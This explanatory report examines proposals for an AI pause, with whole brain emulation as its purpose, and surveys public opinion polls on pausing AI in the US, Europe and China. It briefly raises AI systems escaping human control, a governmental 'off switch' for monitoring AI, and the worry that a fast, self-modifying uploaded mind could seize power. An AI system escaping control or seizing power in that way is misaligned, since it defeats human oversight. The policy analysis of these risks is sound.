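# Would the major powers accept an AI pause, and would they accept mind uploading as its purpose?

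## The proposal and the governments it would need

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who fear that such systems could escape human control have campaigned for one since 2023. A few of them want scientists to use the pause to develop whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour. Most surveys use "mind uploading" to mean transferring or copying a person's mind to a computer by this method. Under their proposal, the pause would last until emulated humans exist and can help make advanced AI safe.

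No country could carry out the proposal alone. The strongest AI developers work in the United States and China, and the chips they need come from a handful of other places. The proposal's prospects therefore depend on what several governments, and to some degree their publics, think about two largely unrelated matters: stopping a technology that many states are racing to build, and creating uploaded minds, a kind of person that has never existed.

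### What a pause would stop

Proposals for an AI pause usually cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies and states would stop training more capable systems, but people could keep using existing ones.

A framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) helps distinguish the variants. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The danger begins when the frontier moves outside the range. Safety research widens the range, and what Carlsmith calls capability restraint holds the frontier back.

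A slowdown makes the frontier advance more slowly without stopping it. Governments might, for instance, require months of testing between one model and the next. This gives safety researchers more time, but the frontier can still leave the safety range later. A fixed-term halt stops the frontier for a set period. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, called for a halt of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The weakness of a fixed term is that developers may resume when it ends, whether or not anyone has made progress on safety. A conditional prohibition has no end date and stays in force until its conditions are met.

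The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets a higher threshold of AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters for a petition, but it would matter for a treaty, because a developer could cross the first threshold and stay below the second for some time.

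The Statement also does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions hold. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public means Americans, the Chinese or everyone. Its signatories interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, said it was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", which sounds like permanent opposition, though he also wants powerful AI tools against disease quickly. The Statement's vagueness may partly explain why its signatories range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

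A pause becomes a moratorium when governments agree to it and bind the developers in their territory. They would need a way to enforce it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, treats building one as a separate step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the team concluded that only one of the four avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, humanity first builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long-term halt. A government could well agree to build the off switch, with its inspections and chip registers, and still refuse to halt development.

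### How to emulate a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the original, while an emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Commercial chatbots that imitate a particular person are simulations in this sense, however lifelike they are.

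The work has three steps: scan, model and run.

To scan a brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Correction can cost far more than photography. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion to proofread it. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve its details. Both methods destroy the brain. A sceptical 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, finds no plausible physical way to read a living brain at the necessary resolution. The first person to be uploaded would therefore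 have to die, at least biologically.

The model has to supply information that the wiring diagram lacks. "A wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain," one neuroscientist told MIT's McGovern Institute. He would add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Scientists know quite well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken and disappear over hours and weeks, which is how learning happens. An emulation without rules for these slower changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug.

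Running the model means computing its activity moment by moment while giving it sensations and a real or virtual body to act through. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 graphics processors of the H100 class, a standard AI chip, and would run at one to about five times the speed of a living person. Its author worked out these rough figures with an AI model's help.

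By 2026 nobody had faithfully emulated even a worm. Biologists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, and models with simulated bodies reproduce some of its behaviour, such as crawling, but the models do not learn. Several complete connectomes exist for the adult fruit fly, but none for the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They also report that no method yet captures every spike of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, only about one in thirteen of those contacted. The median respondent put the chance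 that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a working emulation at around 40%, and expected the first emulated worm around 2045, the first mouse around 2065 and the first human around 2125. When asked the closely related question of whether a preserved brain would still hold readable memories, respondents gave answers that clustered near 10% and near 75%, so few held a view close to the median of about 40%.

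### Why emulation would be the purpose

A pause at the AI frontier would bring the world closer to safe superintelligence only if the range of capabilities that can be developed safely grew in the meantime. Ordinary human researchers could use the time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. That might be enough, but advocates of emulation doubt it.

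MIRI's leaders are the best-known of them. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided that he had been wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Two decades later, in the *Update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the position that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability, but should first enhance human minds, "e.g., via uploading", and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. The *Update* gives uploading as one example of enhancement, and some readers who commented on the text preferred biological routes such as embryo selection.

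Carlsmith describes the strategy of MIRI's leadership as two steps, a global pause and then "enhanced human labor". He discusses both as possible waystations, meaning milestones that would make the rest of the path easier, but he doesn't commit to either and is more interested in AI systems that do alignment research. In his account of the case for emulation, a good enough emulation keeps the person's motives as well as their abilities, so its makers would not have to instil human values in an alien machine. Unlike a person with an enhanced biological brain, it can also be copied in large numbers and perhaps run fast, so copies of one trusted scientist could staff a whole institute. Since emulation may take a long time to develop, a pause might well be necessary to achieve it before superintelligence is built.

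The sceptical memo accepts that last link and rejects most of the others. It estimates that emulation will almost certainly come after AI reaches human level, and that an hour of one emulated person's time would at first cost about $40,000, when an AI or a living expert could do the same work for far less. It argues that without a moratorium, emulations would have no useful role in the transition to superintelligence. The memo's best case for them is a world that has recognised the danger and stopped, and it puts the chance of a world that both sustains a moratorium and has a real use for emulations at about 1%. Whether or not that number is right, emulation needs a pause, but a pause could end in other ways, since living researchers might solve alignment, or governments might decide never to build superintelligence, an outcome Carlsmith classes as "costly non-failure".

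The main objection is that an emulation may itself be dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes an uploaded human who thinks fast and can rewrite their own mind as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Carlsmith argues that we are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits each person's options, and finds little precedent for people routinely refusing power they could seize.

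Making emulation the purpose would also affect how long the moratorium lasts and what it allows. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", while the median estimate among neuroscientists in the survey is about a century. Very capable AI could shorten the wait. The memo's guess is that a human emulation might take somewhat more than a year with such help, but a moratorium would forbid exactly the kind of system that could provide it. Carlsmith mentions a possible compromise, a narrow "scientist AI" that speeds up the neuroscience and does little else. Governments would then have to set a limit that allows that system but excludes the dangerous ones, and it is not obvious that such a limit exists.

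*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that the risk from a finished emulation is worth taking, but that unfinished ones are much more worrying because anyone who understands half of the brain's learning methods can put them into an ordinary AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers AI loosely modelled on the brain less safe than either AI built from scratch or a full emulation, according to *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence*. A moratorium with uploading as its purpose might therefore have to police neuroscience while promoting it. It would also need an exemption for hardware, because a building with 20,000 AI processors looks much the same to an inspector who counts chips whether it runs a person or trains a model.

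### The governments whose consent matters

Here, a government is necessary if its refusal would make a moratorium ineffective, either because it controls something frontier AI requires or because it could keep developing frontier AI after others stopped.

| Government | What it controls |
|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading frontier developers, the dominant designer of AI chips (Nvidia) and the largest stock of data centres |
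| China | The strongest developers outside the United States, many data centres and a chip industry of its own |
| Taiwan | The factories of TSMC, which make most of the world's advanced chips |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits |
| Japan | Specialised materials and equipment for chip factories |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory in AI chips |
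| European Union | Capital, a large market and the power to regulate it |
| United Kingdom | Research talent, capital and the home base of Google DeepMind |
| Russia | Energy, a veto in the UN Security Council and the capacity to run a secret programme |
| India | Engineers, a huge market and room for new data centres |
| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth, cheap energy and new data centres |

Either the United States or China could block a pause by continuing AI development alone. The four chip producers could withhold new chips but could not switch off the ones already in place. The memo's projection, which draws on a published forecast, is that the world's stock will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. Cutting off supply would therefore do very little to limit next year's AI systems, but a great deal to limit those of the 2030s. Taiwan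 might have to take part through export rules instead of signing an agreement, because Beijing claims the island and most states do not recognise its government.

The longer the moratorium, the more of the remaining governments would need to join. None of them looks able to overtake the American and Chinese developers within a year or two, so their refusal would hardly matter to a six-month halt. But each could take in researchers and companies that wanted to escape the rules elsewhere, and the Gulf states could also pay for the electricity. Over several decades their refusal might matter a lot, since that is enough time to build chip factories and train a generation of engineers. Waiting for emulation would therefore require many of these governments to join.

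### Three separate questions

Accepting a pause and accepting uploading are separate decisions. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and two evangelical leaders, but their support for a prohibition does not show what they think of uploading. A government could also fund brain emulation in the hope of testing psychiatric drugs on it, one of the motives that Zanichelli and colleagues list, and still reject any limit on AI.

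The third question is whether a country would accept a pause for the sake of uploading, and the answers to the first two do not settle it. A government might accept both a pause and uploading but object to combining them, because the combined plan would keep its AI companies idle until a difficult science succeeded, then give the most important research in the world to copies of a few chosen people. It would want to know who chose those people and which country they came from. Another government might never let its citizens upload themselves to escape death, yet tolerate a dozen emulated scientists in a guarded laboratory.

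## Polls on pausing AI in North America and Europe

Pollsters have asked Western publics about pausing AI many times since 2023, and most of the results seem to favour one. The widest recent comparison is a survey for Politico by the London research firm Public First, conducted on 13–15 September 2026. It covered more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. In all six countries, more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. Other polls, some from the same month, offered different options and got rather different answers.

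### The six-country poll

Respondents chose between two positions or said they did not know. According to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, one position was that AI is good enough now and its developers should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that developers should carry on because further development would bring significant benefits.

Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. The gap of nearly six points in support for a pause is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but small for countries with such different stakes in the industry. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, 48% supported a pause.

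In the United States and Germany, supporters of a pause were a plurality, the largest group but less than half. Support was highest in Britain, at 50.8%, which is above half by less than the sampling error of 2.2 points. Some news outlets reported that a majority wanted a pause, a mistake that translation may explain. The Greek for "plurality" is literally "relative majority". When relaying Politico's article, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) kept "relative", but Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* dropped it, and Digi24 did much the same in Romanian.

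The pause option also combined two separate opinions, that AI is already good enough and that it is dangerous. Someone with an incurable illness may think AI is far from good enough and still be frightened of it, while someone who sees no danger may be content with current tools. The option did not specify how long the pause would last, who would enforce it or whether other countries would join.

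Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results in more detail. Of 2,064 adults, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters split 44% to 40%, a gap that chance alone could have produced. Only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters were undecided, so the share must have been higher among everyone else, many of whom presumably did not vote. The near-tie among Trump voters probably matters more than the national figure for a moratorium in the next two years, since Trump would have to agree to it.

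Fear of AI was more common than support for pausing it. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) puts the French share at 62.3% and reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. At least 15% of Americans therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. The difference was slightly larger among Trump voters, of whom 61% saw such a risk and 44% chose a pause. People who saw the risk but did not choose a pause may doubt that it would work, expect rivals to ignore it, or not have meant their answer about the risk very seriously.

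Public First also asked whether people would let their country fall behind others in AI if it could then develop the technology more responsibly and safely. In Canada and the United Kingdom 53% accepted this, and according to topontiki.gr pluralities did so in several countries. Nearly half of Trump voters said instead that the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Americans would be giving up more than the others, because the United States is in first place while Canada and the United Kingdom are already behind.

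Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, dismissed the results as a classic technology panic. He pointed out that in every country but Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expected fear to ease as people used it more. Spain fits his account, since Spaniards were more used to AI and less afraid of it. But Germans were also less afraid, without being more used to AI. Age groups within the United States show the opposite of the pattern he expected. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, in December 2025 voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, and they were also more likely to want a slower pace. Age groups differ in much besides their use of AI, so this does not refute Chilson, but it does show the danger of inferring a pattern among individuals from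 a pattern among countries, an error known as the ecological fallacy.

The timing is a better reason for caution. Public First interviewed people while warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, were in the headlines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development, and the heads of two rival companies had agreed with him. People who had never thought about a pause were now hearing about one from the industry.

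### How the alternatives change the answer

The effect of wording is easiest to see in the United States, where pollsters have asked so many versions of the question. News organisations sponsored most of the polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a survey that YouGov conducted on 16–18 September, starting the day after Public First finished its poll. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled Americans on 24–28 September, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the results. In the spring, *The Economist* and YouGov had asked about the pace of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

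Other sponsors work on AI policy. FLI, the think tank behind the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, while campaigning for a prohibition. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The remaining figures come from two polling companies, Gallup and Verasight. Verasight's figures are in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

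| Poll of Americans | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Different paces of development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Views on the pace of AI | 71% too fast |
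| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% to 16% |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | Positions on superhuman AI | 64% want none until it is proven safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards, or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% to 17% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of China | About 80% to 20% |
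| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI is slower, or speed up even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it stopped. AP-NORC's 64% includes people who would be satisfied with a law or two and people who want the laboratories closed. When CBS News offered slowing and stopping as separate answers, most respondents chose slowing. Public First offered only pausing or continuing, so some people who wanted a slowdown must have chosen the pause as the closer option, and others must have chosen to continue or given no answer. The distinction matters because a slowdown only delays the dangerous systems.

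The share of respondents who answered "too fast" was 71% in May and 64% in late September, so there is no sign that September's headlines caused a surge in worry. The comparison is rough because the pollsters used different samples and probably different wording, so the drop is not good evidence that worry declined.

Verasight's question, which got the highest support for anything called a pause, began "Some experts have proposed", which lends the idea some authority, and it gave no opposing argument. The proposal was also mild, covering only systems that can outperform humans at most tasks and ending once stronger regulations were in place. Public First described a vaguer pause, presented the benefits of AI as an argument against it, and found support 19 points lower. The two firms polled thirteen months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

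Support for a pause seems to depend more on the alternatives a poll offers than on small changes in phrasing. In 2023 YouGov asked in more than one way whether people supported or opposed pausing some kinds of AI development, and support stayed between 58% and 61%.

Two AI Policy Institute results best show how support for a ban depends on the alternative. Both come from forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of the stated options. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, but preferred safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of likely voters prefer a ban to no rules but do not prefer one to standards. The institute found a similar shift on data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when standards were an option.

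So for most American voters a ban looks like a second choice. An administration that wanted to avoid a moratorium could probably satisfy many of the moratorium's apparent supporters by requiring safety tests. But if the tests required proof of safety before anyone could build a superhuman system, they would amount to the policy that 64% chose in FLI's survey, and would halt frontier development until that proof existed. The people who choose "standards" and those who choose "not until proven safe" may be largely the same, and the polls do not show how strict a standard they have in mind.

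The most popular measure in the AI Policy Institute's survey, which 86% wanted, was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This term is similarly ambiguous, because MIRI uses it to mean the ability of governments to monitor and halt AI development everywhere. A voter could want to be able to turn off a dangerous machine without supporting a worldwide register of chips.

The Fox News and Gallup questions are less informative because both offered haste as the alternative to caution. Fox News gave a geopolitical reason for moving faster, while Gallup paired speed with weaker safety rules. Respondents preferred caution by a wide margin in both polls. In Gallup's, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping the rules, so Republicans, though almost evenly divided on a pause, do not generally oppose regulation.

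### Europe beyond the two-way choice

French polling is also sensitive to the answers offered. OpinionWay's poll for CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, included different degrees of slowing down. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 42% wanted either to slow AI development strongly or to pause it temporarily, and 8% wanted to accelerate it. Public First's survey offered a two-way choice, and at least 45% of respondents in every country, including France, chose a pause. The pause alone thus drew more support in that survey than a pause and strong slowing drew together in OpinionWay's poll, where milder answers were available.

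Only 8% of French respondents wanted AI to go faster, but about half wanted neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown. They could accept the present pace or a slightly slower one, so the French government could easily disappoint them by speeding AI up or by slowing it sharply.

Other surveys suggest continental Europeans are less worried about AI than Americans and Britons. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% on the continent. Many continental Europeans were neutral or undecided, and more inclined to want rules than bans. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while positive and neutral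 answers were more common among progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a similar division across nine countries, with Australia and Canada among the more negative.

Public First's results are only partly consistent with this. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, but the French were about as worried as the British and Americans about the destruction of humanity. General dislike of AI and fear of catastrophe may have different sources. People can resent what AI does to newspapers or schools without expecting it to kill them, and a survey about AI's effects today will mostly measure that resentment.

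### How many people expect extinction

The share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity depends even more on the question than support for a pause does.

In Public First's survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. This includes the 26% who chose "moderate", the most popular of the three answers. The other 37% saw a greater risk, which is close to the result of an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, an American magazine, 27% called extinction likely, Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

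When YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9–16% included AI. This is the hardest test of the four because respondents had to choose AI over threats such as nuclear war and climate change. Someone could see a moderate risk from AI and still leave it off the list.

Party differences also vary with the question. In the Public First poll, 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. The parties may agree on the most extreme answer and differ on more moderate ones, or Republicans may have started to follow the president, who calls such warnings a hoax. Ipsos reported its results in October, after three more weeks of public argument, but the two polls' questions differ too much to show which explanation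 is right.

### Acting with other countries

A moratorium needs several governments to agree, and American voters are split on international coordination. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from May 2026 in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. In the same poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Coordination is a much weaker commitment than a moratorium and could mean no more than common rules for testing, so the 51% figure is more likely to overstate support for a binding halt than to understate it.

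FLI's survey found more internationalist views. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide about advanced AI, respondents preferred international scientific bodies. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the main answers were the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), followed by the president (11%), all of them American institutions. People who distrust politicians may well like the idea of international scientists deciding when somebody suggests it, without having wanted it before.

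Trust is also a problem outside America. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that respondents in 25 countries tended to trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than the United States or China. A pause would depend mainly on the United States and China, so European voters who want one would have to rely on two governments they trust less than their own.

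Americans seem less convinced than their politicians by the usual argument against a pause, which is rivalry with China. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half said competing with China should be an extremely or very important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China. A CBS News poll found that people wanted slower development but also thought the United States must compete.

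Those two wishes conflict if America slows down alone, but they might not if China were bound by the same agreement. Public First's question about falling behind therefore tests support for unilateral restraint. A Trump voter who rejected that could consistently support a moratorium that China had joined and that inspectors could verify. None of these polls has a reported result on such a moratorium, which is the result negotiators would need.

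### How strongly people feel and what they would pay

Verasight's 67% consists of 36% who strongly favoured a temporary pause and 31% who somewhat favoured it. Another 17% were not sure. Many respondents had probably never considered the matter before the survey, and people in that position often come up with an answer on the spot to be helpful. Survey researchers call these answers pseudo-opinions, and a television advertisement or a speech by a trusted politician could easily reverse them.

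In the survey for *The Argument*, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, which suggests that it matters little to most of them. Since 27% thought that AI would probably cause human extinction and 25% thought so without naming it as a top issue, only about 2% did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore gave AI priority, hardly more than among voters as a whole. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but the share should be many times higher if people fully believed their answers about extinction. The other 4% who named AI did not think extinction likely, so they must have had different worries.

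The fieldwork ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the alarming summer of 2026. AI has since become an issue in several American election campaigns, so it may rank higher now. Even so, a politician deciding whether to confront the country's most valuable companies would want to know how many votes depend on the issue, and counting the people who dislike the pace of AI doesn't measure that.

Pollsters have also said little about the downsides of a pause. Gallup mentioned slower progress and Public First mentioned a lost lead, but both are losses to the nation as a whole. No pollster asked respondents to choose between a pause and a larger pension, or between a pause and earlier treatment for a relative's cancer. CBS News found Americans optimistic about what AI could do for science, and most of AP-NORC's respondents considered economic growth a highly important goal. Support for a pause might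 shrink once opponents linked it to personal losses.

Support for a pause might also grow, because many people expect to lose something as AI progresses. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. One of them, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He might support a pause to protect his job, but companies could keep using the systems they already have, which may be enough to put a driver out of work. He could then feel cheated within a few years.

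### What people would want a pause to be for

None of the reported results covers what scientists or governments should do during a pause. The most relevant details are the conditions for ending one. In Verasight's question, the pause would last until regulations were stronger. In FLI's survey, the condition was that nobody would build superhuman AI until it was proven safe. These conditions imply that the time would be used to write laws or do safety research, but respondents could not say which use they preferred.

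The condition also affects how long people think they are agreeing to wait. A legislature can strengthen its regulations within a year, but the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median date of about 2125 for the first human emulation. Someone who favours a "temporary" pause has not agreed to wait a century. FLI's condition leaves more room for a long pause because it requires proof of safety and sets no date. FLI's respondents might accept a very long wait if experts told them that the proof required it, but it is unclear whether they would accept uploaded minds as those experts.

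About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. This suggests trouble for a moratorium devoted to emulation. If one human emulation needs 10,000 or more AI chips, governments would eventually have to keep large data centres running, and perhaps build more, while telling the public that AI development had stopped.

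## Surveys on AI in China, elsewhere in Asia, Russia and the Gulf

Pollsters have often asked Americans about an AI pause but have hardly ever asked the Chinese. In China they have instead measured optimism about AI, which is far higher there than in the United States. The two small surveys that included a question about a pause found Chinese opinion much more divided than that optimism would suggest.

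### How optimistic, and about what

The most quoted figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which in March and April 2025 asked adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, reprints the results with Chinese data that Ipsos supplied separately. Zilan Qian reports in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* that more than 85% of respondents in China agreed, compared with less than 45% in the United States. Corvino and Li (2024) report in *Survey* that the shares in 2022 were 78% and 35%.

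The other large comparison is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne study with the accounting firm KPMG. (Qian credits it to the University of Queensland.) The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. A *New York Times* article, quoted in New Savanna's blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), gives the best-known result, that 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

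China's state news agency, Xinhua, used the same number in September 2026. Its article *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) attributes the 69% only to "a recent survey". This is probably the Melbourne study, in which case the interviews were more than a year and a half old. A summary of the Chinese results that KPMG (2025) published under the study's title also contains a 69%, but as the share who think current safeguards are sufficient. The match may be a coincidence. In the same summary only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so 69% could have thought the opposite, with about a fifth seeing a balance or having no view.

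| Survey | Fieldwork | What people said | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 2022 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
| Melbourne study | November 2024 to January 2025 | The benefits of AI outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Ipsos | March–April 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| Ipsos | 2026 | AI products and services are exciting | 83% | 33% |

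The Chinese figures vary by more than 15 points, and wording probably explains much of that. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some respondents agree with almost any statement. It also asked about products and services, which may make people think of translation apps rather than systems that could escape control. The Melbourne team asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Excitement is a separate measure, because a person can be both excited and nervous. The survey year also matters, because agreement with Ipsos's statement about benefits rose in both countries after 2022. But the gap between the two countries is at least 34 points in every row, so wording and timing can't account for it.

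The samples are a bigger worry. Stanford HAI cautions that an online survey like the Melbourne one can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. The Melbourne study reports that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls don't remove the effect of living in a city. The distortion may be large. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said they regularly used AI at work, well above the share in most rich countries, whereas data on whole populations show AI adoption rising as countries get richer.

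### The surveys that asked about a pause

Within a week of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, two research centres connected with the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi surveyed 566 people online about its call for a pause. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 27% supported the letter's six-month halt on the most powerful systems. Another 6% wanted a six-month pause in research on all large models, so about 33% favoured some kind of pause. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% did not believe it would be effective.

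American pollsters rarely offer that last answer, and it is hard to interpret. Some who chose it may want a pause that works. In written comments, sceptics called a real halt impossible or dismissed the letter as "just a show". Others thought large models were overrated and there was nothing to fear.

In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. They asked whether respondents would support "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide". About 35% agreed, 43% disagreed and 21% were neutral or uncertain. The word "worldwide" makes this closer to a question about a moratorium than most American survey questions are. It should also have made a pause easier to accept, because China would not have been stopping alone.

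American adults were clearly more supportive of a pause at the time than the Tsinghua students were. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. But this compares the American general public with students at an elite Chinese university. Tsinghua students can expect to benefit from AI, and a poll of students at Stanford or MIT might give similar results.

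The 2023 sample was no more representative, since 92% had already heard of giant AI models, and both surveys predate the events of 2025 and 2026. No later survey seems to have asked the Chinese general public about slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI. Public First, which ran Politico's six-country poll, also questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey published in June 2026, but it did not conduct that one in China either, according to *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) focuses on North America and Europe and describes the global South as starkly underrepresented in survey research on AI.

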